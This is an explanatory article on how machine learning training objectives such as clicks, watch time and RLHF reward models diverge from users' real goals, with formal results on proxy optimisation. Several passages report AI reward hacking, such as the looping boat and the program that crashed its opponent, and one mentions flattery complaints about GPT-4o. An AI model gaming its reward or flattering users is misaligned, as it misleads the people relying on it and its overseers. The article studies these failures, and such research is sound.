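# When a Machine Learning Model's Training Objective Differs from What Its Users Want

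## What models are trained to do and what users want from them

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers choose a training objective, a quantity such as the share of correct predictions or the minutes people spend watching, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make that quantity as high or as low as it can. The user's objective is what the people who use the model, or are affected by it, want from it on reflection, such as sound advice or an evening they do not regret. Hardly anyone can write that down as a formula, so developers train on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. The proxy often works well enough. AI researchers treat the cases where it does not as part of alignment, the effort to make systems do what people want.

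### A video feed

When someone opens YouTube, a model ranks videos for that person. For some years it ranked them to win clicks. When YouTube announced a change, it conceded that this had favoured videos that attracted clicks, including through suggestive thumbnails, over videos that people went on to watch. A later account by YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match but clicks through one video after another of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. Under the old ranking, each of those clicks counted as a success. In 2012 the company added watch time, the minutes a viewer spends on a video, to the ranking. The number of views immediately fell by 20 per cent, while total viewing time rose.

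Clicks and watch time are forms of engagement, meaning behaviour that a website can log for every visitor, but neither shows for certain what the visitor wanted. The YouTube employee who wrote the later account admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. An economist would call those hours a revealed preference, since the behaviour suggests that the viewer wanted the videos. The viewer's stated preference, the answer they give when asked, was different. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time they spent on videos they gave four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in the survey, so the company trained another model to predict their answers. The new target is probably closer to what viewers want, but it is still a rather indirect proxy, because it is a prediction of how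 someone would answer a question about a video.

In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said the aim was long-term value to the user and that no single metric is a good indicator of it. The interview came without supporting data, as the trade publication PPC Land pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell how much each signal counts. Watch time still matters. When YouTube's engineers corrected its satisfaction scores for a bias towards familiar videos, *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) listed the fact that overall watch time did not suffer as one of the change's merits.

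### How an algorithm improves a model

YouTube's engineers described an earlier version of the ranking model in 2016. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes them as saying that its objective was generally "a simple function of expected watch time per impression", where an impression is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail to one viewer. People chose that quantity, and training then adjusted the model to it automatically.

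Training starts from records of past impressions. Each record holds facts about the viewer and the video, whether the viewer clicked, and how long they then watched. The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn these facts into a predicted probability of a click. A loss function converts each prediction into a penalty. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model gave it 0.9, the penalty is 0.11, and if it gave it 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. The training algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average penalty, shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as this kind of gradual tweaking. If a task has a reward to maximise instead of a loss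 to minimise, the algorithm shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the reward.

*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) describes how the engineers used weighted logistic regression to predict watch time instead of clicks. The technique multiplies the penalty on each clicked example by the number of seconds watched. Suppose that 1,000 people see a thumbnail, 20 of them click, and each of the 20 watches for 300 seconds. The clicks have a total weight of 6,000, and the 980 people who didn't click have a total weight of 980. The model therefore learns odds of 6,000 to 980, or about 6.1, which is close to the true average of 6 seconds watched per impression. The weight of a click is the same whether the viewer loved or resented those 300 seconds.

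### Learning the objective from human comparisons

Some goals have no convenient measure to log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. If the robot is trained to maximise a simple formula over its sensor readings, it will often score well while behaving in a way nobody wanted. People can still recognise a good attempt, and the paper's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), builds on that ability.

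In their experiments people watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and picked the better one. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, which gives any piece of behaviour a score r. The scores have to predict the choices by this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward model scores A one point above B, it predicts that a person will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. With a lead of two points, the figure is about 88 per cent. Chess ratings convert a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. The reward model's loss is again −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. A second algorithm then trains the simulated robot to maximise the predicted score. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, without anyone having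 to define a backflip.

Chatbots came to depend on the same procedure. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, an objective that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call "misaligned" with following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The team, at OpenAI, had about 40 contractors write example answers and trained the model on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which yields up to 36 pairwise comparisons, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to raise its reward score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimisation, which is training on a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving.

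The contractors judged that this worked very well. They preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and people who had supplied none of the training data had much the same preferences. But the model was now trained to produce answers that contractors were predicted to prefer, and the contractors had not written the prompts. They had to guess what the customer wanted, and they agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert adds that a reward model combines honesty, tone, length and the rater's own taste into a single number. Developers often judge reward models by how accurately they predict raters' comparisons, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy".

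### Whose objective counts

Several groups of people have a stake in how a model behaves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, count the designer, the user and others affected by the system among the people whose values matter. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish between the organisation that trains a model, the customers who build products on it, the end users and the wider public. The developer and the company that deploys the system can be the same firm, as on YouTube, or different firms, as when a shop puts another company's chatbot on its website. With a tool that screens job applications, the user is a recruiter, but the person with most at stake is an applicant who never uses it. The recruiter and the applicant may want different things, so anyone who claims that a system fails "its users" needs to specify which people they mean.

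What the company wants can also differ from what everyone else wants. Watch time converts directly into advertising impressions, as *Agentic AI* (2026) observes, but research has not settled whether it tracks satisfaction. YouTube's original announcement justified the switch by citing happier viewers, the company's wish to catch up with television, and the revenue its partners stood to earn. A feed that keeps people up until two in the morning might be doing exactly what its owner wants. In that case, an engineer would find no fault in it, and a more accurate model would keep people up later. Ouyang and colleagues see the same possibility for language models, since a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on a platform even if those people don't want to.

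The interests of a company and its users sometimes align. YouTube reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. This is the company's own figure for one kind of content, but it suggests that what is bad for viewers is not always good for business.

### Four places where a gap opens

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, the training objective can miss it because developers chose the wrong quantity to optimize. Amazon, for example, built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the CVs of people it had hired before. According to Rudner and Toner, the tool in effect rewarded resemblance to past hires, although the aim was to find strong candidates, and it marked down CVs that contained words such as "women's".

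Developers may also choose the right quantity but measure it badly. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and that fewer than 2 per cent of those who see it respond. That leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views, and the people who answer may not resemble other viewers. The researchers checked the answers against behaviour and found that satisfied viewers also engaged more. This is somewhat reassuring, but the survey was meant to improve on behaviour as a measure of satisfaction.

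A model may also score well in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Rudner and Toner mention a noughts-and-crosses program that won, as its designers wanted, but by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. In their better-known example, a boat in a racing game circled a harbour collecting points, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. One could equally say that the boat's designers chose the wrong quantity to reward, and real cases often fit both descriptions.

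Finally, people may use a system for something it was not trained to do. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, patients with asthma would lose that treatment and the prediction would no longer be true. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

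None of these gaps is necessarily harmful. A rough proxy can still leave people better off than before, as OpenAI's contractors judged that RLHF did. In the worse case, called proxy failure, maximising a proxy moves outcomes further from the goal it stands for.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than machine learning. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a past statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". He was discussing monetary targets, and he later called the line a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stresses that the regularity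 can be real rather than spurious. It can still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, much as the asthma pattern depended on how doctors behaved.

Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published an article on systems that reward one behavior when their designers hope for another. An update of that article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), argues that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else.

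In economics, a complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions fall short of this for much the same reasons that real contracts do. Nobody foresees everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some terms, just as known techniques cannot teach some goals. They also apply a result about jobs with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task, it may be better to weaken the incentive for that task so that the worker does not neglect the others. Their main interest is in one difference between contracts and reward functions. Law and custom fill the gaps in a human contract, so a courier paid by the parcel knows not to drive across people's gardens. A reward function has no such background, although language models have since absorbed a good deal of it from human writing.

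In 2016, Lipton argued that the demand for interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model works, arises from a mismatch between formal objectives and real-world costs. The usual test scores need only a model's predictions and the right answers, so Lipton reasoned that people who also ask for an explanation must care about something the scores leave out. One of the examples is hiring, where an algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but developers typically cannot optimise the last two directly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) likewise traces the need for explanation to problems that their designers have only partly formalised. These arguments account for the demand for explanations but do not establish that explanations fix the mismatch.

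In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues listed ways a system can cause accidents despite its designer's good intentions, including reward hacking, harmful side effects and differences between training and deployment. That December Amodei and Jack Clark published the boat race example. These papers turned an old complaint about bonuses and targets into a research problem in AI safety.

### What kinds of evidence there are

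Theorems can prove that maximising a proxy must do harm under stated assumptions, but researchers have to observe a particular feed or chatbot to find out whether it meets them. Training experiments come closer to real systems. A researcher can set a task with a known true goal, train a model harder and harder on the proxy, and see when results on the goal begin to worsen, although the "true" goal is usually a simplification itself. Stress tests take models with equal test scores and compare them under new conditions, which can expose differences that were not visible in the scores.

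Audits examine systems already in use, such as an algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. They can measure who loses out, but auditors without access to the system often have to infer why. Experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots can show that the design changed what they felt or did, at least for those people during the trial. Case reports, such as the complaints of flattery before OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, can alert researchers to harms that no trial was designed to detect, but they cannot show how common those harms are and seldom establish their cause.

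## Mathematical results on when maximising a proxy does harm

Every proxy leaves something out, but most are still useful. To find out when the omission does harm, researchers build simplified mathematical models in which they know the true utility, meaning the value of an outcome to the person the system should serve. They then calculate how true utility changes as an algorithm increases the proxy towards its maximum.

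### Goals that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world by a list of numerical attributes, each with a minimum value. Raising any attribute increases both true utility and cost, and the total cost must stay within a budget. Once the budget is used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. An algorithm changes the world in small steps, in any way the budget allows, until the proxy can go no higher.

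Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are finite, a limit represented by the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers maximise A + B.

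Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0. The feed starts in date order, with plenty of diversity and well-being (6 each) and less revenue and quality (3 each). If the algorithm raises A and B in step, the feed passes through these states:

| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
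| Best possible feed | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Nearly at the maximum | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The algorithm reaches the best possible feed but keeps going, because the proxy is only 10 there and can still rise. True utility stays at or above its starting value of 18 until the proxy reaches about 13.4, or 94 per cent of its maximum. It then falls quickly, and raising the proxy by the last 0.14 points removes 2 points of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried all six pairs of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually left the feed worse than it was at the start.

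### Why the omitted attributes collapse

The collapse of diversity and well-being follows from the paper's Theorem 1, which applies to any proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the algorithm settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while an omitted attribute is still above its floor. The algorithm could lower that attribute slightly, which would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum.

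This argument works however much people care about the omitted attribute. It doesn't prove that they lose overall, because giving up something of little value can be a good trade. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the trade must turn bad. For every level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within budget, ignoring the floors, must be compact. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually run out of budget or fall below the given level.

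If the compactness condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The reasoning resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Among the states with true utility at or above that level, one has the highest proxy value. If the omitted attribute can fall further, the algorithm can lower it to reach a proxy value higher than any of those states allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some incomplete proxy can be maximised without this effect. Diminishing returns are enough for compactness, given a few technical assumptions.

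One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, thought that this looked deeper than it was. The reviewer restated Theorem 2 as something close to a tautology, and objected that the result relied heavily on the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute. That criticism seems fair, because the model does not allow for attributes that help each other. In a real feed, better conversations might improve the community's well-being at no extra cost. The theorems do establish that a shared budget and a strong enough optimiser are sufficient for harm, without any bug or malice.

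### Where the world starts

In the feed example, the floors limit the damage, since true utility can't end below 14.14. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that floors like these expose a weakness in Theorem 2.

Neth's example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone reduces beauty to 0 and brings happiness, and therefore the total, to about 4.25. This is slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where the total is 4, but much worse than starting at (3, 3), where it is 6.

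Compactness is too weak a condition to distinguish the two cases, because it holds in both. Neth argues that it is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we compressed the utilities in the example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, the algorithm would end up in the same state and people would regret it just as much, but compactness would no longer hold.

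Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state, because by Theorem 1 it sends all the omitted attributes to their floors. Maximising the proxy might still improve on the present, as it does from (2, 2). Actual Balance is stricter, and requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

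The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, but the start at (2, 2) doesn't. The feed also satisfies it, because with well-being at 0 the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3, less than the starting total of 18. The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A feed that starts with 4 of each attribute, a total of 16, doesn't satisfy it, yet its total still falls to 14.14.

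Neth can only make it plausible that real starting points are balanced, since whether they are is an empirical question. Neth argues that existing arrangements usually have some reason behind them, so an unmeasured attribute probably still contributes something. For example, an academic department's papers have some significance before it starts maximising its number of publications, and that significance could be lost. But a feed that has already lost most of its diversity has little left to lose, and the same proxy might improve it.

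### Proxies that include everything

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Neth points out that a proxy can include everything that matters but give it the wrong weights, a case the model doesn't cover. Suppose the feed's designers maximise 10A + B + C + D. Revenue then ends up near 9.85 and each of the other attributes near 0.99, for a total of 12.8, which is worse than if the proxy had left out diversity and well-being.

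In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. They proved that almost every proxy is hackable if a system can choose freely among all randomised strategies. The exceptions are proxies that rank strategies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases in which one of the two rewards never changes. Intuitively, the two rewards are like weighted sums of the same quantities. Unless their weights are in the same proportion, some combination of small changes will raise one sum and lower the other. More proxies can be unhackable when the system can only choose from a finite list of strategies. A hackable proxy does not always fail in practice, since training may never find the harmful change.

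### Changing the proxy along the way

YouTube has changed its proxy more than once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in principle, a designer can avoid the harm by continuing to change the proxy. The designer estimates each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much true utility another unit of budget spent on that attribute would add. The designer then includes the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and revises it as the sensitivities change.

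At the start of the feed example, revenue and quality are the most sensitive attributes, because the resources an attribute uses grow with the square of its value, so a low value takes less to raise than a high one. The right proxy to begin with is therefore A + B. Once all four attributes equal 5, they are equally sensitive and the algorithm should stop. This guarantee depends on the algorithm never wasting resources. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. In a more ambitious version, the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the algorithm holds everything else constant. The world then converges on the best possible state.

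Neth replies that this requires measurements the designer lacks, which is why a proxy was needed. To calculate sensitivities, the designer must know every attribute and how it affects true utility, and a designer who knew that could maximise true utility directly. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had raised the same objection, and added that holding attributes constant can itself be a bad idea. For example, if the proxy omits a growing tree's height, the algorithm would have to keep cutting the tree back.

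Neth thinks a less demanding version is more realistic, in which people maximise a proxy for a while and stop when things get worse. They then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even this can be hard to tell when harm appears late or has several possible causes.

### When the proxy's error has a heavy tail

A proxy can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy score as the goal plus an error, and studies what happens when someone selects only the highest-scoring options.

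Imagine 10,000 videos with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each video's score equals its quality, except that a fault adds 2 points to ten videos chosen at random. Score and quality have a correlation of about 0.98 across the collection. The top 1,000 videos by score have an average quality of about 0.95, so the score works well for selecting that many. But the top ten are the ten faulty ones, and their average quality is about 0.5, no better than a random pick.

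The outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how often extreme values occur. Extreme values quickly become rare under a normal, bell-shaped distribution, whereas they remain fairly common under a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, as very large fortunes do. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, an option's extraordinary score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional success at the goal.

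El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed several combinations, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, which is the source of the fifth row of this table.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, though the score becomes less informative |
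| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the score stays an excellent guide |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Exponential | Power law, with large errors where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum |
| No lower limit | Heaviest tail for the worst outcomes | Falls without limit |

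Strict selection can therefore be harmless, useless or harmful, and one can't tell which from the overall correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.99 and normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the score remains a useful guide until selection reaches roughly one option in 50 billion. With the same correlation but heavy-tailed errors and a goal that has an upper limit, their rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and a feed that picks ten videos out of millions is far more selective than that.

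The fifth row shows that the outcome depends on more than the error's tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the way the error depends on the goal reverses the usual pattern, so the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails arise when a system changes the people it serves. They simulated a recommender whose users gradually acquire a taste for whatever it shows them, and compared 100,000 versions of it using a test that underestimated how quickly tastes would shift. Test scores and true performance had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score achieved less than 2 per cent of the best true performance available. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling, which seems about right because it is a toy model that represents taste as a single number.

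### Penalties for drifting

RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which is meant to keep a chatbot where its reward model is reliable. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty guarantees a good result.

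If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, penalising departures from the starting model does not ensure that a higher reward makes the model more useful. The starting model will occasionally produce text with an extremely high score. Making such text slightly more common incurs almost no penalty but can raise the average score by any amount. The resulting model has a high reward but has barely changed and is no more useful than before. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit.

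Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 chatbot-written texts. The distributions looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They also searched for text that would fool the larger model, but found none with a high reward relative to its penalty. These results are reassuring for those two models, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors, and they think that errors in practice probably do depend on true utility.

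Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the tail theorems. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error in advance. Since the error could grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy doesn't constrain, they regard the harmful case as a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise. They are right that the point where further optimisation does harm is unknown. But ignorance of the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

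### How much a safe proxy has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people. The danger therefore comes from competence. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold t, which they place somewhere between these two outcomes. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information a proxy needs to stay above the threshold:

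bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and taken for the most attainable outcome. It matters because a safe outcome is of no use if the agent can't reach it. The proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly, in effect as a contingency plan, and the factor 1/p is roughly the number it needs. D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome:

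D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

The number q is the average true reward from maximising an uninformed objective, plus half a standard deviation. If t is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A rater who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so if such comparisons were the only source of information, at least 4 million would be needed.

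That would be expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far greater. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

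The theorem also makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An agent that learned not to disable the safety limits on one power line would not know whether to disable them on the next. Reward models are useful largely because they generalise from one case to another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the requirement stays large if the outcomes within a cluster are also equally attainable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

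The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. The setup again penalises the agent for moving away from a harmless default, and a weaker penalty counts as stronger optimisation. If some harmless behaviours are better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy of that size will do better than the default at some strength of optimisation. Under weak optimisation, the agent uses the proxy's limited information to choose among harmless options, but if optimisation is too strong, it abandons those options to exploit errors in the proxy. The theorem proves that a suitable strength exists but gives no method for finding it.

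### What the theorems leave out

Theorem 1 and Neth's two conditions describe where maximisation ends, but their most obvious omission is how long it takes to get there. Neth concedes that any claim about the short run would need further assumptions about the optimisation process. In the feed example, an algorithm that stopped at 90 per cent of the proxy's maximum would have done some good.

The budget model also leaves out uncertainty and outside events. Neth sketches a version in which each attribute is an expected value, but it ignores how risks to different attributes are related. A real feed only partly controls its community's well-being, which might keep that well-being from falling to the floor. The tail theorems include chance, but most of them treat optimisation as selecting the highest scorers from a fixed pool. Training instead adjusts a model step by step, and the result depends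 on the path it takes. Kwa and colleagues accept that their useless models are only some of those that would earn high reward, and that RLHF may well arrive at others.

The models above also leave out people who exploit the measure for their own ends, such as video makers who learn what a ranking rewards. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this the adversarial mechanism and distinguish it from three others. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for error, as with the faulty videos. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. In the causal kind, someone raises the measure in a way that has no effect on the goal.

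Finally, the theorems can't show how far real systems optimise. Developers limit training with penalties, budgets and early stopping, and a ranking algorithm can only choose among videos that somebody has made. In training experiments, true performance has risen and then fallen, as the budget model predicts, but researchers have to measure where the fall begins.

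## Mathematical results on what clicks, ratings and test scores reveal about users

The models in the previous section start from a proxy that is wrong in some way. Other theorists study how good a proxy could be. Developers can't observe what people want, so they infer it from what people click and which answers they prefer, and they use test scores to judge which model will serve people best.

### The case for trusting behaviour

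Economists have long trusted revealed preferences over stated ones, and the argument is strong for feeds. Watching a video takes time that the viewer could spend on something else, so an hour of watching is some evidence that the hour was worth it. In a survey, people can easily say they prefer documentaries without ever watching one. They may answer to look good, but hardly anyone would watch hours of video to mislead a recommender. Behavioural data is also plentiful, whereas few viewers answer surveys.

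Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, formalise the argument for maximising engagement before criticising it. If people act only on their considered preferences, longer sessions generally mean happier users. They prove that even if people sometimes watch on impulse, maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users as long as no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it has roughly equal value.

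The objection starts with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it in both cases.

### One user with two selves

In their model, a person watches items one after another. If an item appeals to the person's impulsive self, they go straight on to the next. Otherwise their reflective self decides whether to stay or leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe the situation:

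- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item is moreish enough for the person to carry on automatically.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the person then watches another p/(1 − p) items on impulse. The extra items have no value but still use up time. On average, therefore:

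items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1 and a company tries two versions of its feed, one with more science videos and one with more celebrity gossip.

| | v | q | p | Items watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Science feed | 1.5 | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Gossip feed | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |

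Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14, so a company that measured only session length couldn't distinguish them. But the science feed makes a visit more valuable, while the gossip feed removes most of its value. If the company kept adding gossip, sessions would lengthen until p reached 5/6, when people would watch 15 items and gain nothing. With any more gossip, the reflective self would stop opening the app, and engagement would drop from 15 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a heavy user going "cold turkey" and deleting their account.

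Moreishness isn't always bad, because a good presenter can make a video both harder to stop and more worth watching. If v rises by as much as p does, starting from the original feed, the value of a visit climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7 at 12 items, then falls to zero at about 24. Problems can also arise without impulse. A cookery channel that stretches one short lesson into a long series might hold people's interest for 20 items (q = 0.95) but offer less in each (v = 1.1). The visit would then be worth only 2, even to someone with perfect self-control.

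The company in this model cares only about its users' happiness, so the harm doesn't depend on advertising. The model treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. Someone who thinks that late-night videos are a real pleasure, and that the regret is mostly guilt, would value the gossip feed more highly. The model also holds tastes fixed and assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them, but people sometimes open an app for five minutes and lose an evening to it.

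### Data that could tell the feeds apart

In this model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a visit reveals a preference, even though staying doesn't. People also differ in what else they could be doing, so a feed that is harder to stop watching drives some of them away while the rest watch for longer. A company can detect this by counting how many people come back as well as how long they stay. Views of clips that friends share on other sites are less informative because the viewer never chose to visit.

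Pauses also provide evidence of why people keep watching. A suggested break gives people watching on impulse a chance to leave, while viewers who are still interested will carry on. Autoplay makes it easier to keep watching on impulse, so if switching it on increases viewing of gossip far more than viewing of science, the gossip is probably more moreish.

The company can also ask people how long they meant to stay. Viewers of the gossip feed meant to watch 10 items but watched 14, and the excess of 4 implies that p is 0.8. Minimising this excess would be a poor objective, though, because it is also zero when nobody opens the app.

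Satisfaction surveys yield too little data to replace engagement, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check where engagement is a good guide. To notice that a change has made the feed worse, the company would have to compare satisfaction between versions of the feed, not just between sessions on one version. By their formula, 40-item sessions on the gossip feed are worth about 8.5 on average, while 9-item sessions are worth slightly less than zero, because very long sessions mostly come from people whose interest lasted. A survey after each session would therefore show that the longest sessions were among the most satisfying, even though adding gossip had cut the average value of a visit from 5 to 1.

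### Ratings from people who disagree

In RLHF, people compare answers, which gives the reflective self more influence. But RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's choices, even though people disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss of utility with a quantity called distortion, which is the highest average utility training could have achieved divided by the average utility it did achieve. A distortion of 2 means that average utility is half of what it could have been.

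They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses by the rule that reward models use, after multiplying the difference in utility by a number β. The larger β is, the more often people pick the answer they value more. If someone values one answer at 1 and another at 0, they pick the first 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 99.3 per cent when β is 5.

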